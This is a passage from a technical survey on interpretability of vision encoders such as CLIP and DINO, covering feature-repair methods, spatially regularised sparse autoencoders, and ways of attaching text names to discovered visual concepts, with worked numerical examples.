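Smoothing also can't do much for features that are in the wrong place. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, matched CLIP's patches with the names of objects and surfaces on eight benchmarks and measured the mean overlap between the predicted and true regions. A smoother that follows pixel colours raised CLIP's average from 14.1% to 15.2%, while changing the encoder's last layer raised it to 38.2% without smoothing. They argue against smoothing by default because it can obscure how good a model's own predictions are, and the same argument applies to concept maps.

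### Changing CLIP's last block

SCLIP starts from the observation that CLIP often recognises what is in a picture but puts it in the wrong place. In a photograph of a flamingo standing in water, CLIP labelled the bird as water and the water as flamingo. A likely cause is that, in the last layer's attention, patches from very different places collect information from much the same set of patches, so their features describe the whole picture.

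Normally, each patch compares its query with the keys of all the patches. In SCLIP, it compares its query with the other queries and its key with the other keys, and adds the two sets of weights:

Attention = softmax(QQᵀ/√d) + softmax(KKᵀ/√d),

where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, d is their length, and softmax turns each row into weights that sum to one. A patch tends to resemble itself most, so it keeps much of its own content and takes the rest from similar patches. The method reuses CLIP's own matrices and needs no training.

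Wang and colleagues tried several alternatives on the PASCAL VOC dataset:

| Attention in the last block | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 18.8% |
| Each patch attends only to itself (MaskCLIP) | 43.4% |
| Each patch attends to a window of size 3 around it | 42.9% |
| Similar patches anywhere, compared using one random matrix | 57.1% |
| Similar patches anywhere, compared using CLIP's matrices (SCLIP) | 59.1% |

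Restricting attention to close neighbours did no better than removing it, whereas attending to similar patches anywhere in the image did much better. The gain therefore doesn't come from forcing neighbours to agree. SCLIP's formula doesn't use position, so it passes the shuffled control. Shuffling the features as they enter the last block puts the output in the same shuffled order, so any connected regions in the normal output must reflect spatial order already in the incoming features. The random-matrix result supports this reading, because even an arbitrary measure of similarity was enough to find which patches belong together.

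SCLIP can still exaggerate the structure it finds, because averaging similar patches pulls their features together. Suppose eight patches have the single-number features 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If we replace each number with the average of the numbers within 0.15 of it, including itself, we get 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The gap between the two groups has grown from 0.2 to 0.3, and the width of each group has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.2. K-means will therefore find groups that are more clearly separated than they were in the original features.

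#### ClearCLIP and the residual connection

In the larger ViT-L/14, some versions of this new attention did worse than CLIP's original attention. In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its attention output. In their test with ViT-B/16 on the COCO-Stuff dataset, matching category names to the attention output alone scored 11.6%, compared with 4.4% for the sum of the attention output and the residual, and 0.01% for the residual alone.

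ClearCLIP found that a few values in CLIP's residual part become very large, with a maximum in the last layer nearly 90 times that in earlier layers. The same few values are large in most patches, so the cosine similarities between patches are all high. In DINO, the maximum stays fairly steady from layer to layer. ClearCLIP therefore removes the residual connection from CLIP's last block, drops the feed-forward network, and has the attention compare queries with queries or keys with keys instead of queries with keys.

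The residual part can contain information about where things are despite its score of 0.01%. The block computes its attention output from the same input, so whatever makes the attention map clearer must already be there, in a form that doesn't match CLIP's text features. The large numbers may also harm k-means less than they harm text matching. The features (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but their squared distance is 2, the same as without the 100. A large number affects k-means only if it varies between patches, but at this size even slight variation could dominate the distances.

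#### SC-CLIP and a test that doesn't reward tidiness

SC-CLIP uses the similarity between patches in CLIP's middle layers to correct the features of the last layer, and combines features from several layers. Li and colleagues compared it with CLIP and ClearCLIP on a different task, naming everything in a picture. Averaged over four datasets, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 46.4% with CLIP's patch features, 52.5% with ClearCLIP's and 54.9% with SC-CLIP's. The repaired patch features hold more usable information about the contents of the image. These scores are better evidence of this than a neat map, because they depend only on which names are correct.

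CLIP may not use that information, however. It never computes the repaired features when it classifies the spaniel, so a concept found in them belongs to an encoder with a different last block. CLIP's own final patch tokens can't affect its answer either, but they are part of the model. A claim about what CLIP uses would have to concern the features that enter the last block, which do reach the summary token. One could use the repaired features to propose regions, then check whether the same patches also form a group in those earlier features.

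SCLIP and ClearCLIP also don't change the clusters you get from the last layer's keys. That layer computes its keys before any step these methods modify, so k-means will return the same clusters with or without them.

#### Borrowing spatial order from DINO

CLIP-DINOiser smooths CLIP's patch features by making them more alike for patches that have similar DINO features. Li and colleagues list it among the methods that transfer spatial information from self-supervised models.

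This repair fails the shuffled control because the smoothing still produces regions when we shuffle CLIP's features but keep DINO's guidance. Those regions take their shapes from DINO. Suppose CLIP represents the spaniel's ears and neck in the same way, while DINO separates them. The repaired map may show a well-defined ear, but the boundary comes from DINO. The map is still fine for finding ears in photographs, but as an explanation of CLIP it mixes evidence about two models, which only a comparison with CLIP's unsmoothed features can separate.

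### Taking the regions from a segmentation model

A more drastic solution is to let another model draw all the regions. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, which combines MCD's subspaces with the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM divides each of 400 training images per class into its finest regions, and HU-MCD keeps those that cover at least 1% of the image. The network under study encodes each region separately, and MCD's procedure turns the resulting vectors into subspaces. The number of concepts is the average number of regions per image.

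The difficult step is encoding a region without the rest of the image. ACE stretches each region to the network's input size, which distorts its shape and loses its scale. HU-MCD leaves the region where it is and sends a mask through the network along with the image. Each layer ignores values that depend only on hidden pixels, and fills in the area just outside the region with averages of neighboring visible values.

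This filling can erase the shape of a small region with a tight outline, such as a car tyre. HU-MCD therefore lets the first layer process the unmasked image, which gives the network a narrow band of context around the region. If a region covers more than 25% of the picture, the method shrinks the mask slightly, because a large stretch of lawn, for example, could otherwise reveal the outline of the dog standing on it.

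HU-MCD adapts this masking from Balasubramanian and Feizi, who proposed it for convolutional networks. Grobrügge and colleagues tested their version on ResNet-50. A version for CLIP might be easier to build, because a vision transformer can leave out the hidden patches. But CLIP would then encode the ear without the rest of the dog, and the resulting features may differ from the ear's features in the intact photograph.

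HU-MCD also keeps an attractive property of MCD called completeness. It splits the network's final feature h into a part for each of the K concepts and a remainder that no concept covers. The class score is w·h, where w holds the weights for that class, so

w·h = w·h₁ + … + w·h_K + w·h_rest.

The contributions add up exactly to the score, and a reader can see how much of it the concepts leave unexplained. However, any division of the feature space into subspaces, even a random one, would give an exact sum, so completeness does not show that the concepts are real. Completeness also requires that only linear operations follow the chosen layer.

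SAM draws its outlines without access to the network under study, so each region would look just as neat if we replaced ResNet-50 with an untrained network. In a study with human participants, Grobrügge and colleagues found that their concepts were more distinct, which they attribute to SAM's training on human-annotated masks. The neatness of a single region therefore comes from SAM rather than from ResNet-50.

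The network does determine which regions end up in the same concept. If it encodes ears from different photographs similarly, they form a group, which is evidence for the unit claim. One surprising concept for the class "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. But HU-MCD can't discover a unit that crosses SAM's outlines, such as the lower half of an ear together with the cheek. Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may still be incoherent, for instance because the network and people disagree about what is similar. Those disagreements may be the most interesting cases for someone studying the network.

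### Building smoothness into the objective

A standard SAE's objective does not depend on where patches are, so the most direct repair is to add a term for position. Mencattini and colleagues do this in SPATIAL-SAE, which splits each patch's coefficients into two parts, Z = S + R. The smooth part S should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and the remainder R holds whatever is specific to the patch. They use two parts because penalising every difference between neighbouring patches would blur small details such as an eye.

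In place of the standard SAE's assumption that patches are independent, they assume that neighbouring patches tend to agree in S and differ in R. Finding the most probable coefficients then means minimising, apart from constant factors,

‖H − (S + R)D‖² + sparsity penalties + μ [ Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ].

The sums with both i and j run over pairs of linked patches, and the other sum runs over all patches. In the experiments, patches are linked if they are at most two steps apart on the grid. The first sum, the graph-Laplacian penalty, adds up the squared differences between linked patches and so penalizes abrupt changes in S. The last sum has a minus sign, so it rewards differences in R. By itself, it would let training lower the objective without limit by making R larger and more uneven. The term with κ, the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, prevents this.

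If three patches in a row are all linked to one another, κ = 3. A concept with strength 1 in all three has a penalty of 0 in the smooth part, S, and 3 × 3 − 0 = 9 in the remainder, R. A concept with strength 1 in only one patch has a penalty of 2 in S and 3 × 1 − 2 = 1 in R. The lower penalty therefore places a concept that spans linked patches, such as a lawn, in S and one confined to a single patch, such as an eye, in R.

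The encoder first estimates a patch's smooth coefficients from the features of the surrounding patches, without using the patch itself. It then subtracts what these coefficients reconstruct, and a second encoder describes what is left. In the TopK version, each patch uses 16 dictionary entries, 14 smooth and two local.

#### Results and the loss of detail

Mencattini and colleagues trained SPATIAL-SAE on DINOv2 features of ADE20K, a set of photographs in which annotators labelled every pixel. They measured Region Coherence and normalized F1, the previous section's score for how well single entries match annotated objects. For the TopK type of SAE, normalized F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4 and Region Coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both scores also improved for the three other types they tested, and for all four types when they retrained them on a second dataset with the same settings.

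They also report better ratings for map quality and for how consistently each entry shows one thing. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave these ratings after viewing seven images per entry, without being told which method had produced the entry. It was instructed to judge map quality by how completely and tightly a map covers an object, so a high map-quality rating indicates tidy maps but can't show what made them tidy.

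This repair makes reconstruction worse. For TopK, the share of variance explained, R², fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. The loss was larger at high spatial frequencies, where patterns change quickly across the grid. The standard SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly and by 0.37 for those that change from one patch to the next.

Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because concepts mostly extend over several patches. That is plausible for walls, lawns and ceilings, but the repair is riskier for explanations that depend on small parts. A spaniel's eye may fill one or two of the 256 patches, and the outline of the whole dog doesn't show whether the repair preserved the eye.

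The size of the improvement also depends on what one holds constant. The comparison above gives both methods 16 entries per patch. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SPATIAL-SAE with 256 entries, which brought its R² up to 69.1%, close to the standard SAE's 70.4% with 16. Its normalized F1 was then 57.3, practically the same as the standard SAE's 57.5. At equal sparsity, SPATIAL-SAE matches objects better, but at equal reconstruction the advantage disappears. (As noted earlier, this score may be unfair to SAEs with many active entries.)

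SPATIAL-SAE recovered known concepts from artificial data better in 288 of 300 settings. The researchers generated this data from smooth regions and small local details, though not from the method's exact assumption. The result shows that the method works when features have this structure. DINOv2's features seem to have it, since neighbouring patches help predict each other, but CLIP's may have less of it.

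#### Finding the point where tidiness takes over

The weight μ makes it possible to watch a repair change from helpful to harmful. Mencattini and colleagues increased it in steps, using a simpler encoder, and recorded the median change in each score:

| Change in μ | R² | Normalized F1 | Region Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | −5.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | −25.9 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
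| 0.01 to 0.1 | −27.9 | −43.1 | +16.0 |

In the first step, the concepts become more coherent and match the annotated objects better, with a modest drawback. We would expect this if the penalty brings out regions that the features already contain. In the last step, which the previous section described, coherence rises but the match falls sharply. There, the penalty imposes smoothness that has little to do with the objects. Mencattini and colleagues chose 0.001.

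They also compared SPATIAL-SAE with a version that had no local remainder and applied the smoothness penalty to all the coefficients. At the chosen weight, SPATIAL-SAE's normalized F1 was 6.1 points higher on average even though its Region Coherence was 2.9 points lower, so a more coherent set of concepts isn't necessarily better.

The same test works for any repair with an adjustable strength: increase the strength gradually, track a score that the repair doesn't directly optimise, and stop when only coherence improves. The shuffled control is practical here too, since training SPATIAL-SAE on ADE20K takes about ten minutes on one A100 GPU. If the model loses about as much R² on real images as on shuffled ones, the smooth part isn't capturing spatial order in the features.

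Without annotations, one can examine the patches that the repair reassigned. In the previous section's example, a patch in the middle of the ear had mixed in so much of the lawn that its feature was (0.26, 0.74), and k-means left a hole there. A smoother will fill the hole, which makes the map correct about the dog but wrong about the encoder's last layer, where the patch's squared distance is 0.82 from the ear feature (0.9, 0.1) and only 0.05 from the lawn feature (0.1, 0.9). The next step is to check the patch's feature one layer earlier. If it is close to those of the other ear patches, the repair has recovered information that the last block obscured. If it is close to the lawn there as well, the hole correctly showed how the encoder represents that patch, and the repair has removed that evidence from the map.

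## Attaching a text description to a visual concept

K-means and sparse autoencoders return numbered units, such as cluster 3 or dictionary entry 20,714, without text descriptions. One way to describe a CLIP concept is to compare its vector with the vectors of many phrases and keep the nearest, but single patches match words poorly, as noted earlier. The last layer's keys are even less suitable, because CLIP never converts them to the space it shares with its text encoder. DINO has no text encoder, so its concepts can't be matched to phrases this way.

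Most naming methods therefore compare the phrases with something other than the concept's raw vector, such as an altered photograph or a record of which images contain the concept. What a method compares the phrases with largely determines which mistakes it makes.

### Showing CLIP the region

Sammani and Deligiannis circle a region in red or blur its surroundings, encode the altered photograph with CLIP, and look for the nearest phrases. They use only the outline of the cluster, and each cluster needs its own altered copy of the photograph. Others had found earlier that marking a region like this worked much better than cropping it.

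The phrases come from a fixed list of candidates called a descriptor bank. GPT-3.5 wrote the list by answering which visual features help distinguish each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a photo. Removing repeats across classes left 4,229 phrases. The phrases don't include class names, so they can apply to other classes. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote "can be hung from a tree" for swings, but the phrase can also describe a monkey.

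Sammani and Deligiannis also tried newer language models and differently worded questions. The best combination raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy using the phrases from 67.93% to only 68.56%, so they kept the original phrase bank. That is reasonable for classification, but here the phrases also have to name image regions. A language model asked what distinguishes a cocker spaniel is unlikely to mention its elbows. If a cluster covers the elbows, the method still returns the best-scoring of the 4,229 phrases, even if none of them describes elbows.

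The method also names each region separately in each photograph. The same cluster can therefore be called "long feathered ears" in one picture and something else in the next, although k-means groups these regions as one concept.

One can name DINO clusters the same way, by drawing the circle and letting CLIP choose the phrase. But the phrase then describes what CLIP recognises in that part of the picture, which may not be what made DINO group the patches. This is also true to some extent of CLIP's own clusters, because the patch features that formed a cluster are not used to choose its name.

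### Why regions share a phrase, and what optimal transport does about it

Suppose the bank has only three phrases, and CLIP gives these similarities for two copies of the spaniel photograph:

| | "long feathered ears" | "a long snout" | "a striped tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears circled | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Muzzle circled | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Both regions get the description "long feathered ears". The two copies differ only in where the circle is, so their vectors are similar, and a phrase that fits the whole photograph has an advantage in both.

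Optimal transport is a method for planning shipments from several sources to several destinations. Here, each region ships a fixed amount to the phrases, each phrase can receive only a limited amount, and the plan should favour pairs with high similarity. The limit prevents "long feathered ears" from receiving the full amount from every region. If each phrase could be matched to only one region, the best plan would correctly match the ears to "long feathered ears" and the muzzle to "a long snout", for a total similarity of 0.28 + 0.26 = 0.54.

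Sammani and Deligiannis use a softer version. They convert each similarity c to exp(τc), where a larger τ concentrates the plan more on the best matches. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then alternately rescales the table's rows and columns until they have the required totals. Usually, all phrases have the same total. In that case, with two regions, the winning phrase for a region is the one with the largest margin, which is its similarity to that region minus its similarity to the other. For the muzzle, the margins are −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so "a striped tail" wins, although it is the least similar to the muzzle of the three phrases. Sammani and Deligiannis reduce this risk by keeping only phrases that score more than 0.02 above the median.

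To test the step, they measured the entropy of the phrases within each image, which is lowest when all regions share one phrase and highest when no phrase occurs twice. It rose from 1.70 to 2.34 for k-means concepts and to 2.33 for PCA concepts. The calculation doesn't involve the picture, so a higher value is not evidence that the phrases are accurate. Five phrases drawn at random from the 4,229 would all be different 99.8% of the time, which would give them the highest possible entropy.

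Sammani and Deligiannis reason that the clusters are different parts of the object and so should have different descriptions. This holds only if the clustering worked. If k-means has split the ears into two clusters, both should be called "long feathered ears", and a reader could notice the split from the repetition. Optimal transport tends to give one of the two clusters a different phrase, which hides the split.

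### Matching activation patterns over many images

A single photograph is weak evidence about a concept that may occur in thousands. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name a neuron according to which images activate it:

1. CLIP encodes a large set of unlabelled images and a list of words, normally 20,000 common English ones. Each word gets a column of scores, one for each image.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each one, the method records the neuron's activation, averaged over the picture.
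3. The neuron gets the word whose column best matches its activations.

The same procedure could name a k-means concept if we used the number of patches in the cluster as its activation.

The result depends heavily on how one measures the match in step 3. Cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best measure, SoftWPMI, gives a word t the score

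Σₓ log[1 + bₓ(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t).

Here bₓ, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that image x is among the neuron's top images, and p(t|x) is the probability, derived from CLIP, that the word t fits the image. If bₓ is 0, the image contributes log 1 = 0. If bₓ is 1, it contributes log p(t|x), a heavy penalty when the word fits badly.

The last term raises the scores of words that rarely fit. With λ = 1, a word with an overall probability of 0.1 gains 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 gains 6.9. Like optimal transport, this prevents a few general words from being chosen for every concept, but it still allows two concepts to have the same name.

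CLIP-Dissect suits DINO well because it only requires DINO and CLIP to process the same images, without translating DINO's vectors into CLIP's space. It also takes only four minutes to name all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50.

The word list still limits what the method can name. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct name is its class. The similarity between assigned and correct names, where 1 means the same meaning, averaged 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names. The method often found the right name when the list included it, but a user who doesn't know what a concept is can't make sure that the list includes its name.

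#### Matching patch by patch

Averaging a concept's activation over the image discards its location. A concept for licence plates, for example, is active in photographs of cars, so the word "car" fits its top images very well.

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) uses this example to motivate a spatial version of CLIP-Dissect. The system trains one sparse autoencoder on patch features and another on whole-image vectors, and learns which local concepts make up each global one. To name the local concepts, it compares every patch with every word, using the smoothed patch features of CLIP-DINOiser, and then runs SoftWPMI over patches instead of images. For the licence-plate concept, the relevant patches are on the plate itself, where "licence plate" should fit better than "car".

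They tested the naming step separately by treating the outlines of 40 annotated object parts as perfect concepts. The list of 51 possible names covered the 40 parts and 11 kinds of object. The spatial version named 45% of the parts correctly and gave 20% the name of the whole object, compared with 37.5% and 27.5% for CLIP-Dissect.

In both comparisons, the difference is three parts out of 40, so the evidence for an improvement is slight. Even with perfect outlines and only 51 names to choose from, the better method was wrong more than half the time. The concept maps can't have caused these errors, which leaves the matching of patches with words.

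This method can also name DINO concepts, since it compares maps rather than vectors. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained their autoencoders on DINOv2 as well as CLIP. But the method can't name a part that CLIP-DINOiser fails to distinguish from its surroundings, and the smoothing makes this failure more likely for very small parts.

### Choosing the words first

The methods above find a concept and then look for words to describe it, so a concept may have no suitable name. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which instead starts with a list of phrases and finds a vector in the network for each one.

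For every class, GPT-4o-mini writes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove the class name, vague words such as "object", and near-duplicates. LAD then makes 49 copies of each photograph, each with a small red circle at a different position on a 7 × 7 grid, and encodes them with CLIP. The similarity between a phrase and each copy gives a rough map of where the phrase applies.

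LAD sets the coefficients Z in H ≈ ZD equal to the text maps and learns only the concept vectors D, whereas other methods learn both matrices. It finds D by minimising ‖H − ZD‖² while keeping every entry of D non-negative. If the seventh column of Z holds the map for "pointy ears", the seventh row of D becomes the "pointy ears" vector, so the concept is named from the start.

For a new image, LAD keeps D fixed and estimates the coefficients from the network's features alone. These coefficients produce the map a reader sees. This map reflects the network under study better than CLIP's rough map does, but its label may no longer be accurate. If the vector learned for "whiskers" mostly encodes the cat's face, the map labelled "whiskers" will cover the face.

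#### With and without the language anchor

To measure the effect of the fixed text maps, Akash and colleagues compared LAD with ordinary NMF, which learned its own coefficients from the same features. These are the results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, along with those of three other methods that produce unnamed concepts:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
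| The same features without the anchor | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Insertion measures how much of the network's performance returns as the most important concepts are put back, and deletion measures how much is lost as they are removed. Higher scores are better for both. The accuracy of the rebuilt features was 1.000 with and without the anchor.

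Akash and colleagues conclude that language helps the method find directions that affect the classifier's predictions. The drop from 0.902 to 0.507 is large, but language isn't necessary for a high deletion score. FACE uses no text and reaches 0.939 by requiring the rebuilt features to give the same predictions as the originals.

The gain may also have little to do with what the phrases mean. Most of the photograph stays the same as the circle moves, so the 25 text maps may all be nearly flat. Each learned vector could then absorb part of the average feature, and removing a few of them would damage the prediction whatever phrases they were paired with. A simple control is to give the cat photographs 25 phrases written for electric guitars. If the deletion score stays near 0.9, the meaning of the phrases isn't responsible for it.

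#### Transformers and missing phrases

LAD doesn't require the network to have a text encoder, because CLIP makes the maps. But DINO and most CLIP encoders are transformers, and LAD has so far worked poorly on those. On a ViT-B/16, its maps were diffuse. For example, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. Maps for colours and textures, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, were better.

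The deletion score on this transformer was 0.02. Akash and colleagues don't consider it comparable with the others, because the classifier reads the summary token, which they left intact. For the same reason, the transformer's high accuracy and insertion scores, both 0.98, are weak evidence that the concepts capture what the network uses.

LAD can only use phrases that the language model listed. Grobrügge and colleagues found human hands as a concept for the tailed frog class, but the language model is unlikely to list hands for a frog. LAD would then have to divide the evidence from the hands among other phrases or leave it unexplained.

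A list of phrases written from the class name can also point to the wrong part of an image. On photographs of skin lesions, phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly matched the lesion's border, and LAD's deletion score was only 0.418. Akash and colleagues think the network relied more on the texture inside the lesion.

### Translating what drove the decision

A well-named region may have had no effect on the classifier's answer. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, therefore begin with the answer and do not outline a region at all. Their method, TEXTER, has four steps:

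1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the classifier's feature for the photograph. TEXTER gives each entry a contribution score, based on how the class score changes as the entries grow from zero to their actual values, and keeps the six highest.
2. An optimisation procedure generates a new picture, the concept image, that activates these six entries as strongly as possible.
3. The classifier encodes the concept image, and a small learned layer translates the result into CLIP's space.
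4. TEXTER ranks 130 phrases by similarity and returns the top three.

In one example, a classifier recognises a cat in a photograph with prominent cushions. An older method, Text-To-Concept, translates the feature of the whole photograph and returns "cushions", while TEXTER returns "whisker spots".

Transformers need the autoencoder. A ViT gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph in only 11% of cases without the autoencoder, compared with 99% with it. For a small DINO transformer, the figures were 8% and 89%. A ResNet-50 reached 92% without the autoencoder. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to transformer features being more entangled, so that the six strongest raw neurons don't isolate what mattered.

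#### A translation layer for DINO

Step 3 is the most direct way to link DINO to text. The layer computes h(f) = Wf + b, where f is the classifier's feature. Training adjusts W and b to make h(f) match CLIP's vector for the same image. It uses 20% of ImageNet's training images and no captions.

The layer learns only what helps to predict CLIP's vectors. If DINO distinguishes two kinds of fur that CLIP represents identically, preserving the difference does not reduce W's training error, and no phrase can express it, however long the list is. The layer is also trained on photographs, but TEXTER uses it on generated images, where the translation may be less accurate.

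The list of phrases is a further limit. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the predicted class. If a classifier recognises spaniels by the grass around them, the first 100 phrases are unlikely to mention grass, so it will probably be on the list only if Qwen adds it. Some phrases also describe things that a picture can hardly show, such as "pair bonding behavior" for the bee eater, a bird.

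#### When a false description may be the right explanation

One classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's phrases for that prediction included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The classifier may have mistaken twigs in the background for parts of an insect, in which case "slender antennae" helps explain the error, even though it misdescribes the picture, which contains no insect. A method that names visible regions would at best have produced "twigs", which is accurate but doesn't explain why the classifier predicted an insect.

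Such a phrase is hard to check because a reader can't compare it with the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues report that TEXTER's phrases fit the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's. However, TEXTER has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its phrases for their similarity to those same images.

### Asking a multimodal model

Another method, which needs no list of phrases, is to show a model the images in which a concept is strongest and ask it to describe what they share. An early system, MILAN, used a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of the images that most strongly activated individual neurons. Oikarinen and Weng found that its descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

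Current multimodal language models can describe visual concepts in text without special training. Wittenmayer and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check how pairs of concepts were related, and the first part of its task was essentially to name them. For each concept, the model received five photographs and a copy of each with everything outside the concept faded to white. It had to summarise the pattern in the visible parts and judge whether the concept was consistent.

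The option to call a concept inconsistent is an advantage over picking the nearest phrase, which always produces a name, even for a cluster scattered over an ear, a paw and a fence. GPT-5.5 judged at least one concept inconsistent in 273 of 1,000 pairs.

This works with DINO without any additions, because the model uses only pictures and maps. The description can also use any words, so a bird cluster that includes watermarks could be called "heads, tails and watermarks".

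The model can't describe anything missing from the examples. For example, the five strongest images may all show spaniels' ears, while weaker ones show shaggy rugs. The examples may also share something irrelevant. If a DINO cluster forms only because its patches are at the top of the picture, the examples will probably show sky, and "sky" will seem like a good name. Adding examples with medium and weak activation would help with both problems, as would adding pictures that have sky but lack the concept.

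### CFM: a complete system

CFM, by Wittenmayer and colleagues, both finds concepts in image patches and names them. It takes the last-layer patch features of a CLIP ViT-B/16 and smooths them with CLIP-DINOiser. As the previous section explained, concepts found in such features belong to a repaired encoder and not strictly to CLIP. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries, trained on about 2 billion patches, then describes each patch using 12 entries on average.

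The autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder, with its entries divided into six groups. The first group, of about 65 entries, has to rebuild the features as well as it can by itself, the first two groups have to do the same together, and so on. This encourages early entries to represent broad concepts, such as ships, and later ones to add details, such as what makes a ship a sailboat.

CFM next looks for pairs of broad and specific concepts. For concepts i and j, it computes the share of j's total activation that falls on patches where i is also active. If the sailboat concept has a total activation of 100, with 90 on patches where the ship concept is active, the share is 0.9. CFM makes i a parent of j when the share is at least 0.75. Because CFM compares concepts patch by patch and not across whole images, the cow concept doesn't become related to the field concept just because cows stand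 in fields.

#### Naming a detail

The smoothed patch features remain in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so CFM can compare an entry's vector directly with words. This works for broad concepts but fails for specific ones. For example, the term nearest to the vector of CFM's entry for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

A late entry holds only what the earlier ones leave out. Suppose the text vector for "potatoes" is (1, 0), for "baked potato" (0.9, 0.4) and for "Inspiron" (0, 1). If the potato concept already supplies (0.9, 0), the later, more specific concept adds only (0, 0.4). That vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with "Inspiron" and only 0.41 with "baked potato". Adding back the potato concept's contribution gives (0.9, 0.4), which matches "baked potato" exactly.

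CFM therefore names concept j by finding the words closest to

b + dⱼ + Σ dᵢ,

where b is the autoencoder's constant term, dⱼ is the entry's own vector, and the sum runs over its parents. In practice, it also weights each vector by how active that concept typically is where j is strongest.

CFM's vocabulary is much larger than the descriptor bank of Sammani and Deligiannis. It combines common English words, words and expressions that people rated as fairly concrete, and frequent terms from internet captions. CFM also uses different sentence templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "something that is …" for adjectives, because the usual "a photo of a …" favours nouns. In a human study, the resulting names were closer to people's own descriptions than randomly chosen names were, but random names are a weak baseline. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs improvement.

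DINO's own features can't be named this way because they don't share a space with text. They would first need a translation layer like TEXTER's. In CFM, DINO only guides the smoothing.

Adding the parents also changes what the name refers to. The sum approximates a typical patch where the concept is active, while the entry's own vector is only what the concept contributes to that patch. If an entry represents the shine on a potato's skin, the sum may still be closest to "potatoes". The same could happen with a dog's collar if a broader dog concept is almost always active on the patches where the collar concept is active. CFM would then add the dog's vector to the collar's, and the result might be closest to "dog".

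## How the text goes wrong, and how to test it

If a collar is labeled "dog", a reader can spot the error because the shaded region is not a whole dog. Errors are harder to notice in scattered clusters, where the phrase may fit the photograph but describe none of the patches in the cluster.

### From scattered patches to a wrong phrase

Suppose a cluster contains eight patches of the spaniel photograph. Five lie on an ear and have the feature (1, 0), and three lie on the grass and have the feature (0, 1). The descriptor bank has three phrases in the same space: "feathered ears" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "dog on grass" at (0.8, 0.6).

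The simplest way to name the cluster is to average its features and take the nearest phrase. The average is (0.625, 0.375), or (0.857, 0.514) after scaling to length 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.857 to "feathered ears", 0.514 to "grass" and 0.995 to "dog on grass".

The method picks "dog on grass", although it isn't the nearest phrase to any single patch. An ear patch has a similarity of 1 to "feathered ears" and 0.8 to "dog on grass", while a grass patch has a similarity of 1 to "grass" and 0.6 to "dog on grass". A reader who checks the phrase against the photograph will see a dog on grass and probably accept the phrase.

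The number of stray patches matters in an uneven way:

| Grass patches out of eight | "feathered ears" | "dog on grass" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.877 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.990 | 0.707 |

One stray patch leaves the phrase unchanged, two produce a tie, and three change it. The change depends on the bank as well as the cluster. If the bank lacked "dog on grass", "feathered ears" would score highest, at 0.857, and the output would not show that this phrase doesn't describe three of the patches.

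Sammani and Deligiannis keep only the largest connected region before naming a concept. In this example, that leaves the five ear patches and restores "feathered ears" with a similarity of 1. But the phrase covers only five of the eight patches the encoder grouped, so it describes the filtered region rather than the concept.

Real pipelines don't average patches like this. Sammani and Deligiannis encode a marked copy of the whole photograph, where scattered patches cause a different problem. Suppose the eight patches span nine rows and seven columns of the grid. The smallest box around them holds 63 patches, 55 of which don't belong to the cluster, so a red circle drawn around the eight takes in most of the dog. Blurring the surroundings instead leaves a few sharp 16-pixel squares, each too small to recognise, while the blurred dog is still obvious. Either way, CLIP is likely to give the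 highest score to a phrase about the animal or the scene.

This gets worse when one photograph has several scattered clusters. Their marked copies look nearly the same, so optimal transport assigns the phrases based on tiny differences.

Sammani and Deligiannis also blame scatter for their inaccurate phrases, but they didn't compare scattered clusters with coherent ones.
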